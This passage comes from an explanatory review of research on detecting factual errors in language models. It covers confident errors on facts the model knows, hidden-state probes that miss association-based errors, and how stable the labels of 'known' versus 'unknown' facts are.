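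The Alice and Bob opening is an odd test of knowledge, because a model playing a mediocre student might give wrong answers to fit the role. *HACK*, a follow-up study (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added plainer openings, including requests to be accurate. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

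Across all the openings, the models gave wrong answers to between 3 and 14 per cent of the questions they had shown they could answer, and between 9 and 43 per cent of those errors were confident. The models were therefore confidently wrong on no more than about 6 per cent of the known questions, but a detector based on uncertainty will tend to miss these errors.

Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the labels "known" and "unknown" reflected a difference inside the models. They took the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's hidden states as it answered. This adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown ones. This gap supports the labels, although most errors on known questions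 remained.

These errors would be recoverable by Kim and colleagues' test, since another prompt produced the right answer. An error can therefore be hard to detect even when rewording the prompt easily corrects it.

### Do hidden states show truth or recall?

If probes detect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true, they will miss errors that come from strong but misleading associations. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama near "Chicago" might name Chicago as his birthplace, and its hidden states might closely resemble those produced when it recalls a true fact.

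Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of thousands of people. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name. (Attention carries information from one token to another.) If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as based on an association with that person. Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others.

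The table gives AUROCs for separating each kind of error from right answers, using Llama.

| Signal | Errors built on an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state for the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
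| How often people view the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal did much worse on errors based on an association than on other errors. With Mistral, the best probe scored 0.63 on the association errors and 0.92 on the others. The probes still did better on association errors than the answer's probability did, so hidden states contain some information about these errors, but too little for a reliable detector.

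This result comes partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They picked out wrong answers that depend on the person's name as strongly as right answers do, so a probe that uses attention to the name was bound to do poorly. They acknowledge this for attention, but point out that separate experiments on the hidden states gave the same pattern. It is also harder to attribute the poor score for consistency to the sorting, since consistency is measured only from the text of the answers.

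Errors built on an association, which are harder to detect, are more common in answers about well-known people. For the people with the most Wikipedia views, 14 per cent of Llama's answers were errors of this kind and 34 per cent were other errors. For those with the fewest views, the figures were 1 and 94 per cent. Errors built on an association therefore made up about 29 per cent of all errors about famous people and 1 per cent of those about obscure people. Testing a detector mainly on obscure subjects would overstate how well it works on popular ones.

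Differences in how the two studies group errors may explain why Cheang and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with the advantage of hidden states in Kim and colleagues' tests. A persistent error can come from a fact the model never learned, in which case hidden states may show that the model is recalling nothing. It can also come from a false association that the model learned well, which hidden states reveal poorly. Both results could be right if most of Kim and colleagues' persistent errors were of the first type. Sorting the same answers by both studies' criteria would settle the question.

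### How much do the labels depend on the test?

An error counts as persistent if the model makes it under every rewording tried. Another rewording could still produce the right answer, which would show that the model can reach the fact even if later rewordings fail. Kim and colleagues accept this and treat their count of persistent errors as an upper limit on the number of facts the model can't reach.

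The evidence that the labels are stable is fairly good. Labels from about ten rewordings agreed well with labels from all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. Extra rewordings kept turning some persistent errors into recoverable ones, but the share levelled off at around 18 to 24 per cent. Llama gave identical text under different sampling settings only 34 per cent of the time, yet its labels agreed 85 per cent of the time. But the agreement between ten and 30 rewordings is somewhat inflated, because the ten are drawn from the same 30. A new set of rewordings from another writer would be a harder test.

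Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. If a model doesn't know an answer but has a 2 per cent chance of guessing it on each independent attempt, it has an 18 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 45 per cent chance in 30. One lucky guess would be enough to make the error count as recoverable, wrongly suggesting that the model knew the fact. For half of the recoverable questions, Gemma was right on no more than about 17 per cent of the rewordings, and Llama on no more than about 13 per cent, so some of those right answers could be guesses. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't generally make the right answer more probable. This is evidence against the rewordings giving hints, but the models could still have guessed correctly.

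A stricter rule would reduce the problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question to label what a model could solve. They required one right answer for open-ended mathematics and three for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier. A similar rule for factual questions would probably move some recoverable errors into the persistent group.

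Rewording can also miss knowledge in the model. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the first token of the right answer in their middle layers. They counted the token as readable if it had stronger support in those layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. In a substantial share of the failures, the right token was readable, but the model went on to produce a different one.

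Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support in the final layer to the level typical of successful answers. For most of the models, this made the token the first choice in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A fact can therefore be readable inside a model without being easy to elicit, and the same error could count as "known" by one test and "unknown" by another.

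The other main objection is that Kim and colleagues ran the 14 methods on only two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and only on short factual questions, although the stability curves looked similar for three more models, Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B. There is some evidence that confident errors don't disappear as models grow. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-27B's errors were as confident as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more so. Instruction tuning made errors more confident. About 20 per cent of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 per cent of the tuned version's reached at least 0.9.
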